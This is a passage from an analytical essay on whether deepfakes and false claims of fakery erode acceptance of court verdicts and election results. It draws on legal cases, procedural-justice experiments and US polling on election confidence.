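Calling a genuine recording fake is risky if someone can show that the denial is false. Suppose a denial brings a benefit B if people believe it and an extra loss C if somebody disproves it. It is worth trying only if the chance that people believe it is greater than C ÷ (B + C). A politician who would lose ten points of support over a recording, and another five if voters learned that the denial was a lie, needs the denial to work more than a third of the time. A criminal defendant who faces ten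 years in prison, and perhaps six more months for a failed lie, needs it to work only about one time in twenty.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the consequences of lying reduce the liar's dividend much more for people with reputations to protect than for people with little left to lose. Institutions can make it more likely that somebody will disprove a false denial by keeping the original file, recording everyone who handled it and finding a second witness.

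American judges have so far given little weight to unsupported claims that a recording is fake. In 2020 an Illinois appeal court rejected the argument that new technology makes all recordings suspect, because nobody had offered evidence of tampering. A Virginia court reasoned similarly in 2023. Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, gives two more examples of lawyers suggesting that evidence was fake. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was prosecuted over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, claimed that incriminating video was a deepfake, and the jury convicted Reffitt on five counts. In 2023 Elon Musk's lawyers raised the possibility of deepfakes in a lawsuit over a death involving a Tesla, but the case settled just before trial, so no jury considered the suggestion.

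A lawyer who hints that a recording might be fake risks little. The federal rule that lets judges punish baseless claims covers signed documents in civil cases, not what a lawyer says aloud to a jury. The main risk is that jurors will stop believing the lawyer's other arguments.

### Price, detection and money

Appert needed actors, sets and skilled retouching, while a forger now needs only a text prompt. This matters most when volume helps the forger, since one person could submit dozens of fabricated items that support each other or flood an election office with them. Defenders of the view reply that lying has always been easy, that courts limit it by requiring a person to vouch for each item under oath, and that AI can increase the number of fake videos without increasing the number of people willing to commit perjury for them.

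That is a good reply for trials, though weaker than it sounds, because prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges. It does not help with clips that people watch on their phones, which nobody has sworn to. For those, Diamantis and colleagues rely on people learning to be more careful. They argue that internet trolls did not destroy belief in the written word because readers worked out that a sentence's appearing online is little reason to believe it, and began to look at who wrote it and why. They expect the same with video, and call the present a "bumpy period" in which fakes are spreading faster than awareness of them. The evidence on this is mixed. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), an opinion article, cites studies in which deepfakes misled people no more than false text or pictures taken out of context, but also early research in which seeing deepfakes lowered people's trust in genuine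 news. Those studies concern news and did not directly examine verdicts or election results.

Courts have never needed to identify a fake by looking at it. This is a stronger reply than the partial precedent of Mumler's ghosts to the worry that fakes experts cannot detect are a sharper break with the past. Diamantis and colleagues imagine a trial over a car crash that a stranger caught in the background while filming her dog doing a trick. She testifies that she did not notice the crash, that the video is just as she shot it, and that the original is still on her phone. AI could have generated the whole scene, but she had no reason to fake it, keep it and then lie about it under oath. Her lack of motive makes the video credible, however good forging tools become.

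The example is easy, however, because the person filming was a stranger. Many important recordings come from someone with a stake in the case, such as an employee who secretly records a harasser when nobody else is present. Diamantis and colleagues say that if courts ever do exclude recordings as a precaution, they should exclude only those from people with a plausible motive to lie, which could easily include the employee. They also see no problem if jurors come to doubt recordings in general, since jurors are supposed to bring their own scepticism to court. Even if this is the right way for a jury to reason, a jury that discounts a genuine recording and acquits a guilty person has reached the wrong verdict, and the victim has good reason not to accept it. Recording devices that sign their files cryptographically would help, but a forger could still point such a camera at a screen playing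 a fake.

The comparison with earlier forgeries is weakest on cost. An ordinary witness can say "that is my bedroom" for free, but a forensic examination can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Delfino. In the United States each side normally pays its own experts, even if it wins. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but the parties usually split the bill. In 2021 Pennsylvania prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfake videos to harass her daughter's rivals. She denied it and could not afford an expert. A private firm examined the files for free, but only after the case had become national news, and the prosecutors later admitted that they could not prove the videos were fake. A defendant without publicity might have had no way to rebut the state's claim that the recordings were fake.

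Delfino proposes that whoever introduces a deepfake, or claims that the other side's evidence is one, should pay up front for the examination and any hearing. A party who shows both hardship and good faith could ask the judge to shift the cost to the other side or to appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense. The proposal would make frivolous denials more expensive, raising C in the calculation above. But someone framed by a fake would also have to pay up front or persuade a judge to make an exception. The plan also needs new legislation or court rules.

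Diamantis and colleagues' argument implies a different reply, that rich parties will gain nothing by hiring experts if experts eventually cannot detect fakes at all. Cases will then depend on witnesses, phones and records of who held the file, which poor parties can sometimes supply cheaply. But rich parties can still pay investigators to find witnesses, so the inequality would probably shrink rather than disappear. It is likely to be worst while detection is expensive and works only some of the time.

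### Few contests and steady acceptance

On this view, lawyers will raise the possibility of deepfakes more often, but few disputes will go further, because the person objecting will usually have no specific grounds for suspicion, as in *Amyda*. The record up to 2024 is consistent with this prediction. Diamantis and colleagues searched the legal database Westlaw in September 2024 and found the word "deepfake" in only twenty American cases. They knew of no reported case in which a judge had found a deepfake among the evidence, though the fabricated witness video in *Mendones* has since come to light. The low count is weak support, because Diamantis and colleagues think that courts have probably missed some deepfakes.

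The prediction about acceptance is easier to test. People should keep accepting decisions when independent evidence supports the recording and they know it does. The pessimists' probability calculation gives nearly the same result for these cases, so the two camps disagree about how many decisions have such support, and about whether people will disregard it out of a vague sense that anything could be fake. Institutions are coping much as they did with photographs if hearing about deepfakes reduces acceptance only of decisions that rest on one interested party's recording, but not if it also reduces acceptance of verdicts backed by several witnesses who have nothing to gain.

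## The view that fair procedure counts for more when facts are uncertain

Someone who cannot tell whether a recording is genuine can still see whether the judge let the defendant challenge it. Social psychologists have studied how much fair procedure matters to people since the early 1970s, and some argue that it matters most to people who are unsure. If they are right, people would pay more attention to procedure as they grew more doubtful about evidence, and they could still accept the verdicts of a court that visibly treated both sides fairly, even when nobody could prove that a recording was real. This view goes further than that of Diamantis and colleagues, who claim that trials will keep working because witnesses and other evidence can show which recordings to believe.

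### Control over the evidence

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research by comparing two kinds of trial. In an adversary trial, each side gathers and presents its own evidence, usually through a lawyer, while in an inquisitorial trial the judge or a court investigator does most of this. Their laboratory experiments, published in the 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, compared how well the two systems work and how people perceive them, according to a review by Diamond and Zeisel.

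*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports an early experiment by the same group. The researchers led 111 male students to believe that they stood accused of wrongdoing, though all of them knew they were innocent. Some students had an adversary trial and others did not, and the researchers then told each student that the court had found him innocent or guilty. Some rated the trial before hearing the verdict and others afterwards, so the researchers could check whether the verdict affected opinions of the trial. Students who had an adversary trial thought better of it and of the verdict, even when the court found them guilty and they knew it had got the facts wrong.

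Most citizens only watch trials or read about them, so observers' reactions matter too. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, put 99 students who thought they were innocent through one of four procedures while another 124 people observed. Earlier experiments had found that defendants and observers were both more satisfied with adversary trials, and Latour wanted to know why. According to Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994), Thibaut, Walker and their students repeated the work in several Western European countries and found only minor differences, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect American students' preference for the American system.

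Thibaut and Walker thought that people wanted control over the evidence because it gave them more influence over the result. But in a 1990 experiment by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, people thought a procedure was fairer if they could give their views, even when the experimenter had already made the decision. Tyler and Lind concluded that people also treat procedure as a sign of their standing in the community. An official who listens to them is treating them as members whose opinions count. This is why Tyler's account of a fair procedure includes respect and trustworthy motives as well as voice and neutrality.

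Tyler tested these ideas outside the laboratory by interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents and speaking to 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reports that people's opinions of the police and courts depended more on how fairly officials had treated them than on whether they had got what they wanted. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

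There is more dispute about whether fair procedure makes people accept a decision that goes against them than about whether it makes them obey the law in general. In 1989 the political scientist James Gibson found that people who thought the US Supreme Court's procedures fair were hardly more willing than others to accept a ruling they disliked. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that the effect is indirect, because fair procedure improves people's view of the Court's authority, which in turn makes them more willing to accept its rulings. Gibson answered that people might instead call the procedures fair because they already thought the Court legitimate.

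Giving people a say can also make a procedure seem less fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research showing that people have to feel heard, and cites a study in which speaking up had this negative effect when people had little hope of influencing the result. That finding fits poorly with the 1990 experiment. A judge who listens to the claim that a recording is fake, and then admits the recording without giving a reason, may get little credit for having listened.

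### Debtors and defendants in a Dutch court

*On Why Procedural Justice Matters in Court Hearings* (Hulst, van den Bos and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 58 people who had asked a Dutch court for relief from their debts, which would remain if the court refused. If it agreed, they would have to hand over all their disposable income for three to five years, after which they could be free of what they still owed. After the hearing, they rated on seven-point scales how fairly the judge had treated them and how much they trusted Dutch judges.

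Among litigants who went into the hearing as usual, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.67, which is high for questionnaire answers. Hulst and colleagues estimated trust at 6.85 for people who felt they were treated one standard deviation better than average, and 5.39 for people who felt they were treated one standard deviation worse.

Before the hearing, the other litigants, chosen at random, had answered three questions about a time when they acted without inhibitions. Among them the correlation was only 0.09. Hulst and colleagues reason that people in unfamiliar and unsettling places normally pause to work out what is going on, and use the judge's treatment of them as a clue. They think the questions made litigants less inclined to pause. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked 86 criminal defendants about judges' legitimate power instead of trust.

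This helps to answer the objection that trusting people rate everything highly, since answering a few questions before the hearing should not have stopped them doing so. But the evidence is thin. The main analysis covered only 46 of the 58 debtors, and psychologists disagree about whether reminders of this kind have reliable effects. The average rating for fair treatment was 6.35 out of 7, so few of them can have thought their judge unfair. The researchers randomised the questions but not the judges' behaviour, and they did not measure whether litigants accepted the rulings.

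### Procedure as a substitute for trust

Fairness heuristic theory, which Lind and Kees van den Bos helped to develop, explains why fair procedure should matter most to people who are unsure. Anyone who accepts an official's decision risks being exploited, so it helps to know whether the official is trustworthy. People seldom have direct evidence of this, but they can quickly see whether the official listened to them and treated them like everybody else. They use the fairness of the procedure as a rule of thumb for judging the official, and then the decision.

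On this theory, procedure should lose its influence over people who already know whether to trust the authority. Van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Lind tested this in 1998. They told some participants that the authority was trustworthy, told others that it was untrustworthy, and told the rest nothing about its trustworthiness. Participants who had been told nothing reacted better to the outcome if the authority had let them give their opinion. Those who had been told either way did not show this effect.

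Even someone who weighs evidence carefully would react roughly this way. Suppose an honest court's hearings look fair two times out of three, and a dishonest court's hearings look fair one time out of three. A hearing that looks fair then doubles the odds that the court is honest, and one that looks unfair halves them.

| Belief that the court is honest, before the hearing | After a hearing that looks fair | After a hearing that looks unfair |
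|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 90% |
| 75% | 86% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 25% | 40% | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 3% |

The hearing determines whether someone who starts at 50% ends up believing that the court is probably honest or probably dishonest. For someone who starts at 95% or 5%, it makes a difference of only about seven points. It makes no difference to someone who thinks dishonest courts put on fair-looking hearings as often as honest ones do. The numbers are invented, but the general pattern holds for any hearing that is better evidence of honesty than of dishonesty.

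Van den Bos then varied how uncertain people felt. In three experiments reported in *Uncertainty management* (2001), some participants answered two questions about their thoughts and feelings when they are uncertain, and others did not. The fairness of the procedure had a stronger effect on how those who answered the questions felt about their treatment. Van den Bos and Miedema (2000), in *Toward understanding why fairness matters*, made a similar argument about people who have been thinking about their own death.

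None of these experiments concerned doubt about evidence. The participants in 1998 lacked information about the authority, and those in 2001 had been thinking about uncertainty in general. A person who doubts a video may still be sure about the court and trust the judge to decide whether the video is genuine. In an interview with Sutton (2024), *Fairness brings together psychological processes that matter in society*, Van den Bos extends the idea to missing information, arguing that people rely heavily on the perceived fairness of officials when "personal and informational uncertainty are high". Not knowing whether a recording is genuine is a kind of informational uncertainty, so it is reasonable to apply his argument to doubts about evidence.

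### Undecided people and convinced people

If the theory applies to fabricated evidence, fair procedure should make an institution seem more legitimate to citizens who are unsure about it, but do little to persuade those already convinced that it cheats. Someone who believes that prosecutors plant fake videos can easily see a judge's courtesy as part of the deception.

People who are wary of an authority but not convinced that it is untrustworthy are a different case. Van Dijke and Verboon (2010), in *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, used the same theory to predict that people with low trust in authorities pay particularly close attention to how fairly a tax office behaves. That seems to contradict the 1998 result, in which learning that an authority was untrustworthy made procedure irrelevant. Both could be right, because in the table a person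 who starts at 25% reacts to the hearing much more than a person who starts at 5%, although a survey might describe both as having low trust.

Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and colleagues found in three studies that people who trusted an authority reacted especially badly when the outcome and the procedure were both poor, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well when both were good. A fair hearing can therefore help a trusting person accept a loss, but it does much less for a distrustful person who loses. This is discouraging for elections, because the losers whose consent is most in doubt often distrusted the officials beforehand.

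Two other limits apply to courts and elections. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found in two experiments that having a voice affects people less when they depend heavily on the authority's decision, and suggest that such people assume the authority may ignore them. A fair hearing may therefore influence the public more than the defendant. Ståhl (2008), in *Reactions to outgroup authorities' decisions*, starts from the frequent finding that when an authority belongs to a different group, people's reactions depend little on the procedure and a great deal on the outcome. Many voters see an election official from the other party as a member of a different group.

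### Whether a court that can be fooled looks fair

The procedural view treats fair procedure and reliable evidence as separate reasons for accepting a decision, but people may call a procedure fair partly because they expect it to get the facts right. When Hulst and colleagues measured how fairly debtors felt treated, one item was that the judge had used all the necessary information. A debtor who thought the judge had relied on a forged bank statement would probably have given this item a low rating, however polite the judge had been.

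Chen and colleagues provide useful evidence on this, although they were studying whether people would think AI judges fair. They gave Americans a short story in which a man loses a case. The 1,710 people in the first experiment read about a refund for a damaged camera, a bail application or a manslaughter sentence, and the 5,086 people in the second read only the bail story. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anybody could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. In the second experiment, a hearing raised the procedure's fairness rating by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and a decision that people could follow raised it by 0.30. Having an algorithm decide lowered it by 0.58.

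They then estimated why the algorithm seemed less fair. About 29% of the gap came from people expecting it to be less accurate, and 27% from people expecting it to be less thorough. Another 12% came from people thinking the algorithm understood John's perspective less well, and only 2% from people thinking John had less of a voice.

If people judge courts in the same way, the main difficulty for the procedural view is that fabricated evidence threatens the perceived fairness that is supposed to make up for it. Someone who thinks judges cannot tell a deepfake from a genuine recording will expect more wrong verdicts, and may then rate a patient, even-handed hearing as less fair than they would have rated the same hearing ten years ago.

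However, the percentages support the objection less than they seem to. They describe what explains the gap in perceived fairness between a human and an algorithm, not what makes a procedure seem fair in general. Voice could matter a great deal and still explain almost none of the gap if people thought John had about as much chance to speak before a machine as before a judge. For example, suppose each extra point on the voice scale raised perceived fairness by half a point, and people rated John's voice only 0.024 points lower with the algorithm. Voice would then account for 0.012 points of the gap, the figure Chen and colleagues estimated.

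Their estimates also require an assumption they call strong and impossible to verify, roughly that no hidden trait of the participants affected both their expectations and their fairness ratings. They allowed for one such trait, trust in legal authorities, but there may be others. The effect of a hearing doesn't depend on this assumption because they assigned hearings at random, and hearings had an effect even though they described every decision-maker as highly competent. The reported standard error implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the effect was small, roughly a sixth of that.

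In the first experiment, the refund story depended on a disputed physical fact, whether the camera had a smudge that discoloured its photographs. In the other stories, the police had found drugs in John's car, or John had pleaded guilty. The estimated benefit of a hearing was largest in the refund case, as the view predicts, at 0.46 points against 0.21 for bail and 0.29 for sentencing, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The results also fit the objection. Without a hearing, people rated the fairness of the refund procedure at only 3.2, against 4.3 for bail and 4.6 for sentencing, perhaps because many of them thought John was right about the camera. The stories also differed in other ways, such as how much John stood to lose.

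The best reply to the objection is that people want accuracy but can seldom observe it. Hardly anyone can check whether a court was right about a disputed video, but people can see whether it was thorough, by letting each side's expert examine the file, asking who had held it, and explaining in plain words why it accepted or rejected the recording. This thoroughness is part of procedure, and in the study by Chen and colleagues it explained almost as much of the gap as expected accuracy did. If this reply is right, doubts about recordings damage perceived fairness most when officials dismiss them.

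Courts also have a fair way to decide when a fact stays in doubt. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that cannot tell whether the decisive video is real should acquit. Election authorities are in a harder position because somebody has to take office even if the result is still in doubt.

The reply is convincing for people who follow a case closely, but less so for the many who learn only the verdict. If they hear about the court's care with the evidence at all, it may be from commentators they already agree with. The reply also concerns only how courts look, and a court can be thorough in public and still accept a fake. Van den Bos thinks people are good at telling sincere fairness from a pretence of it, but he also tells Sutton that distrust is sometimes justified and that fair process cannot repair what is fundamentally wrong with an institution.

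### Having a say and trusting the government

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed much larger samples of adults in 33 of its member countries, mainly online and mostly between September and November 2025. On average, 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). The share with high or moderately high trust in the courts was 54%.

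The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31% of respondents felt that people like them have a say in what the government does. Of those who felt they had a say, 69% trusted the national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they did not. This 47-point gap, which matters most for the procedural view, is much larger than the gap between people with and without financial worries (18 points) or between supporters and opponents of the governing parties (26 points).

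The link between feeling that one has a say and trusting the government is still only a correlation. Having one's side in power could produce both, since people who voted for a governing party were more likely to feel they had a say (38% against 25%) and to trust the government (54% against 28%). But this explains little of the gap in trust between people who felt they had a say and people who didn't. If this feeling made no difference to trust within either camp, and the camps were equal in size, those figures would produce a gap of only about 4 points. The OECD also found that the link held after allowing for people's votes, country and trust in other people.

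Reverse causation is harder to rule out. People who trust the government may assume that it listens, and people who are disgusted with politics may give low scores to every question about it. The share who felt they had a say was 31% in 2021 and 2023 and 32% in 2025, while trust in government fell from 43.2% to 40.8% and then recovered to 42.7% in a similar set of countries. These changes are too small to show whether one follows the other.

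A formal chance to speak is evidently not enough to make people feel heard. In the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), 68% thought that voting has a moderate or significant influence on what the government does, but only 32% expected the government to adopt opinions given in a public consultation. Belief that the government uses the best available evidence, which 42% held, was also among the strongest correlates of trust. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding about accuracy and thoroughness, and it suggests that institutions cannot rely on voice alone. The survey is only indirect evidence about hearings, though, because it concerns a say in national policy and trust in government rather than acceptance of a particular decision.

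### Acceptance without certainty

A direct test of this view would start with people who all doubt the same recording and know of nothing that corroborates it. Half would see only the verdict. The other half would also see that both sides had examined the recording and that the judge had applied the same rules to each and explained the result. If the view is right, the second group should be more willing to accept the verdict but no surer that the recording is genuine, and the difference in acceptance should be widest among people with no settled opinion of the court. Researchers would also need to ask participants to rate how fair the hearing seemed. If doubt about the recording lowers that rating as much as it lowers belief in the recording, fair procedure cannot make up for doubtful evidence.

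People who expect institutions to cope as they did with earlier forgeries would predict that few people in either group will accept the verdict, because no independent evidence supports the recording. Pessimists would expect doubt about the recording to undermine the verdict however the judge behaved. On the procedural view, people will accept the verdict if they can see that the process was fair, even if the facts remain in doubt.

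## The view that people accept decisions when their side wins

Many political scientists doubt that a fair process does much to persuade the losing side to accept a decision. They think people accept decisions they wanted, resist those they did not, and then judge the procedure and the evidence to match. On this account, a losing candidate's supporters who call a video fake would have found some other complaint thirty years ago, such as a lying witness or a crooked clerk. Better forging tools should therefore hardly change how many people refuse to accept a decision.

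### Procedure and outcome in the same experiment

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Sweden. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue that most research on fair procedure had examined only part of how procedures affect acceptance. A procedure affects how fairly people think a decision was made, and that judgement affects their willingness to accept it. Both effects must be strong for a change of procedure to affect acceptance much. In 2009, the group reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 included experiments that varied the procedure itself, and only three of those measured acceptance of a decision.

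Esaiasson and colleagues studied the procedure and the outcome together. In most of their experiments, people read a short story. In a typical one, their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. After saying whether they favoured a ban, they read that voters in a referendum, local politicians or experts at the school agency had decided for or against it. In the field experiments, the researchers gave high-school classes about $290 each on average, which they could keep for a celebration or donate to Doctors Without Borders. The pupils debated the choice, and then the class decided by a procedure the researchers had randomly assigned. Everyone rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

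Researchers approached 312 adults at Gothenburg's central station. All the scales run from 0 to 1. Letting citizens vote, instead of leaving the decision to experts, raised perceived fairness by 0.285. A rise in perceived fairness from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance, so the vote raised acceptance by 0.285 × 0.378, or 0.108, through perceived fairness. The vote also had a direct effect of −0.011, for a total of 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which added 0.196 × 0.378, or 0.074, to acceptance. It also raised acceptance directly by 0.323, for a total of 0.397, about four times the effect of the vote.

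| Experiment | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of preferred outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols: referendum or experts (312 travellers) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ban on begging: referendum or local council (1,001 adults) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Class money: fair vote or forced second vote (210 pupils) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Average of 18 comparisons using stories | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average of 9 comparisons using real money | 0.02 | 0.21 |

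The experiment on begging is the most useful for judging how the general public responds, because it used a random sample of Swedish adults and an issue then high on the national agenda. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by about 2.5 points on the original seven-point scale. Holding a referendum raised it by about 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The averages are simple averages of the published results, and some comparisons share participants. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as about twice the procedure effect, which is conservative, since it was at least two and a half times as large in 24 of the 27 main comparisons. The outcome effect was statistically significant in all 27, while the total effect of procedure was significant in only seven.

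When pupils imagined a decision about money for their class, getting their way raised acceptance by more than 0.5. When real classes made the same choice by similar procedures, it raised acceptance by about 0.16 to 0.26. Studies of imagined decisions therefore probably exaggerate how badly people take losing, although in both settings the outcome mattered far more than the procedure.

Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports a similar result from two survey experiments on the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but giving citizens influence over it generally did not make it more acceptable. Arnesen concludes that people prefer what political scientists call stealth democracy, in which citizens are involved as little as possible. The Finnish euthanasia experiment had broadly similar results.

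### Why losers think the procedure was unfair

In 25 of the 27 Swedish comparisons, people who got the outcome they wanted also thought the procedure fairer. This is a problem for older studies that asked people how fair a process was and whether they accepted its result, then correlated the answers.

Suppose a hundred people go through the same procedure, and half of them win. Of the 50 winners, 80% call the procedure fair and 90% accept the decision. Of the 50 losers, 40% call it fair and 40% accept. Suppose also that, within each group, those who call the procedure fair are no more likely to accept than those who do not. A researcher who ignores who won will find that 44 of the 60 people who called the procedure fair accept the decision (73%), compared with 21 of the other 40 (53%). This gap arises because winning made people more likely both to call the procedure fair and to accept the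 decision, not because fair treatment produced acceptance. Real studies often control for the outcome, but the correlation is still inflated if they measure the outcome crudely, for example by recording that a defendant received a fine but not whether the defendant expected prison.

The Swedish estimates have a related weakness. Esaiasson and colleagues assume that perceived fairness affects acceptance and not the reverse, but they concede that this is probably too simple because people may not clearly separate the two. Their estimate of 0.378 for the second step could therefore be too high. The estimates of procedure's total effect don't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the procedures at random. The estimates of the outcome's total effect are slightly less secure, because in six later experiments everyone read about the same result and the winners were those who had wanted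 it.

Calling a procedure unfair after a loss need not be self-serving. Suppose two colleagues compete for a prize, and the judge is from one colleague's department. A biased judge would choose that colleague eight times out of ten, and an unbiased one five times out of ten. If the other colleague thinks there is a 50% chance that the judge is biased, they should raise that to 62% after losing and lower it to 29% after winning. If they start at 5%, a loss should raise it only to 8%. So the same loss can reasonably make one person distrust the judge and barely affect another, depending on what they expected beforehand.

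Ståhl and two colleagues tested something close to this with students at a Swedish university. In the first experiment, 128 students imagined that a manager from another department was choosing between them and one of the manager's own staff for a desirable post. Some read that this manager often favoured the home department, and others that the manager never did. A chance to argue their case raised acceptance from 5.94 to 6.61 out of 7 among students who expected no bias, but made no significant difference among those who expected it. In the second experiment, another 128 students competed for a real bonus prize. Having a say in the decision reduced their wish to protest from 4.36 to 2.95 out of 7 when the supervisor was known for being unbiased, but only from 3.83 to 3.63 when the supervisor was known for bias.

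Having a say reduced protest when people thought the authority honest, which qualifies the view that only winning matters. This finding fits poorly with fairness heuristic theory, which predicts that procedure matters least to people who already know that an authority is trustworthy. The evidence that expecting bias makes losing worse is weaker. Students who expected bias wanted to protest more after losing (4.09) than after winning (3.36), and those who did not expect bias showed no such gap, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

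If the pattern is real, friends of a defendant convicted on video evidence are likely to call the video fake mainly if they already suspected the police, regardless of what they have read about deepfakes.

### What leaders say

Most voters never see the evidence for an election result, so many rely on politicians they trust to tell them whether the count was honest. Berlinski, Doyle, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, ran a survey experiment after the 2018 US midterms, when several prominent Republicans had alleged fraud without evidence. Reading such claims lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of President Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore that confidence, though the claims did not reduce support for democracy itself.

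These politicians persuaded people inclined to believe them by assertion alone, without a fake video or a real one to call fake. This supports the idea that the possibility of fabrication gives people a convenient new justification for doubts they would have anyway. Officials can also raise confidence by explaining how they count votes, but a party's leaders have an advantage in persuading its supporters.

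The 2026 midterms suggest that leaders' influence has limits. Before the vote, the Trump administration tried to persuade Americans that the results would be untrustworthy. Natalie Note's *Poll* (2026), an article for the voting-rights site Democracy Docket, described a survey in which the public, and Republicans in particular, remained unconvinced. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) reported that most Americans were not confident that Trump would accept a Republican defeat.

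The Democrats won the midterms and Trump accepted the results at first, but many Republican voters doubted them. According to NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026), fewer than half of Republicans told pollsters at the University of California San Diego that the elections had been free and fair, and 52% trusted the accuracy of the count. After Trump's win in 2024, more than 80% had confidence in the counting. Losing seems to have mattered more than what Trump said in the days afterwards. But Republicans had also heard claims of fraud for years, and one poll isn't enough to tell how much of their doubt came from those claims.

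### Confidence changes with the president

American polls show that voters have more confidence in elections when their party holds the White House. *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 925 registered voters, conducted from 8 to 12 October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The share of Democrats with a great deal or quite a bit of confidence that officials would count the votes accurately fell from 75% in 2022, when Joe Biden was president, to 55% in 2026, with Trump back in office. Over the same period, the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 38%, independents stayed at 34%, and the figure for all voters fell from 50% to 45%.

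A 67-year-old Republican voter in Oklahoma told the reporters that President Trump's presence would deter cheating because election officials would be "running scared". But a Democrat in Illinois had lost trust in the count because Trump and other Republicans might intimidate voters or seize ballots.

Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections' fairness and accuracy?* (2026) provides a longer series on the share of adults who were very or somewhat confident that the coming election would be fair and accurate. The party figures include independents who lean towards each party.

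| Survey | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 75% | 46% | 59% |
| August 2022 | Biden | 46% | 81% | 64% |
| July 2024 | Biden | 47% | 77% | 61% |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55% | 58% | 55% |

An election result can change people's confidence in elections within days. The States United Democracy Center's *Survey* questioned the same 1,222 Americans from 26 to 30 October 2026 and again from 7 to 16 November, just before and after the midterms. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that US elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. People learned who won between the two rounds, while their knowledge of deepfakes can't have changed much.

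Republicans reacted the same way to winning in 2024. Connecticut Public's *Election confidence among Republicans surges after Trump's win, a new poll finds* (2024) reported that almost nine in ten voters thought officials had run that election well, in sharp contrast to 2020. People's preferences about procedure can reverse too. According to CBS News, most Republicans now want more federal oversight of their states' elections and most Democrats do not. In 2021, under Biden, these positions were reversed.

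Trust in government also fell long before AI could have been the cause. In 1964, about three-quarters of Americans told the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, that they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. By 1994, about a fifth did. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017. Anyone who attributes today's low trust to synthetic media therefore has to show that trust would otherwise be higher.

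### What the reversals can and cannot rule out

Supporters of both parties have become more aware of fakes, and majorities of both told AP-NORC pollsters that AI-generated election misinformation is a major problem. If that worry were the main influence on confidence, confidence should have fallen in both parties, but it rose among Republicans.

Worry about fabricated evidence could still have made both parties less confident than they would otherwise have been. In the AP-NORC figures, confidence fell by 20 points among Democrats and rose by 12 among Republicans. If Trump's return raised Republican confidence by as much as it lowered Democratic confidence, and something else moved both parties by the same amount, then the change of president moved each party by 16 points in opposite directions and the other influence lowered both by 4. On the same assumptions, Pew's figures for 2022 and 2026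 also give 16 points for the change of president, with a shared fall of 7.

The assumption that the two effects were equal may well be wrong. In the AP-NORC poll, about nine in ten Democratic voters thought the president attempting to influence elections was a major problem, compared with about two in ten Republicans. This gave Democrats an additional reason to lose confidence, which alone could produce the apparent shared fall. Independents, who have no party in office, should show a general decline most clearly, but the polls differ on them. AP-NORC found no change between 2022 and 2026, while PBS News' *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows* reported an 11-point drop since October 2024 in independents' confidence in how state and local governments run elections. The pollsters asked different questions and covered different periods. A general decline of a few points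 is possible, and fabricated media could be one of its causes, as could anything else that affected everybody.

Fakes might also make losers' doubts stronger. People may worry about AI all the time but apply that worry only when their side is out of power. If so, doubt would still shift between the parties with changes of office, but it would grow stronger as fakes became common, and the gap between the parties should have widened. Pew's surveys show no such widening, with gaps of 29 points in April 2020, 35 in 2022, 30 in 2024 and 3 in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic had made many Democrats expect disruption in 2020.

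Control of office also does not fully explain the 2026 figure. With their own president in power, Republicans were slightly less confident than Democrats, and 20 points less confident than in 2020, when they also held the presidency. Some beliefs hardly change when the presidency changes hands. In April 2026, only 37% of Republicans thought that "no ineligible voters are permitted to vote" described US elections well, against 79% of Democrats, and Pew Research Center says such differences have barely changed since 2018. Control of office explains changes in confidence well, but it is less useful for explaining how much confidence people have to begin with.

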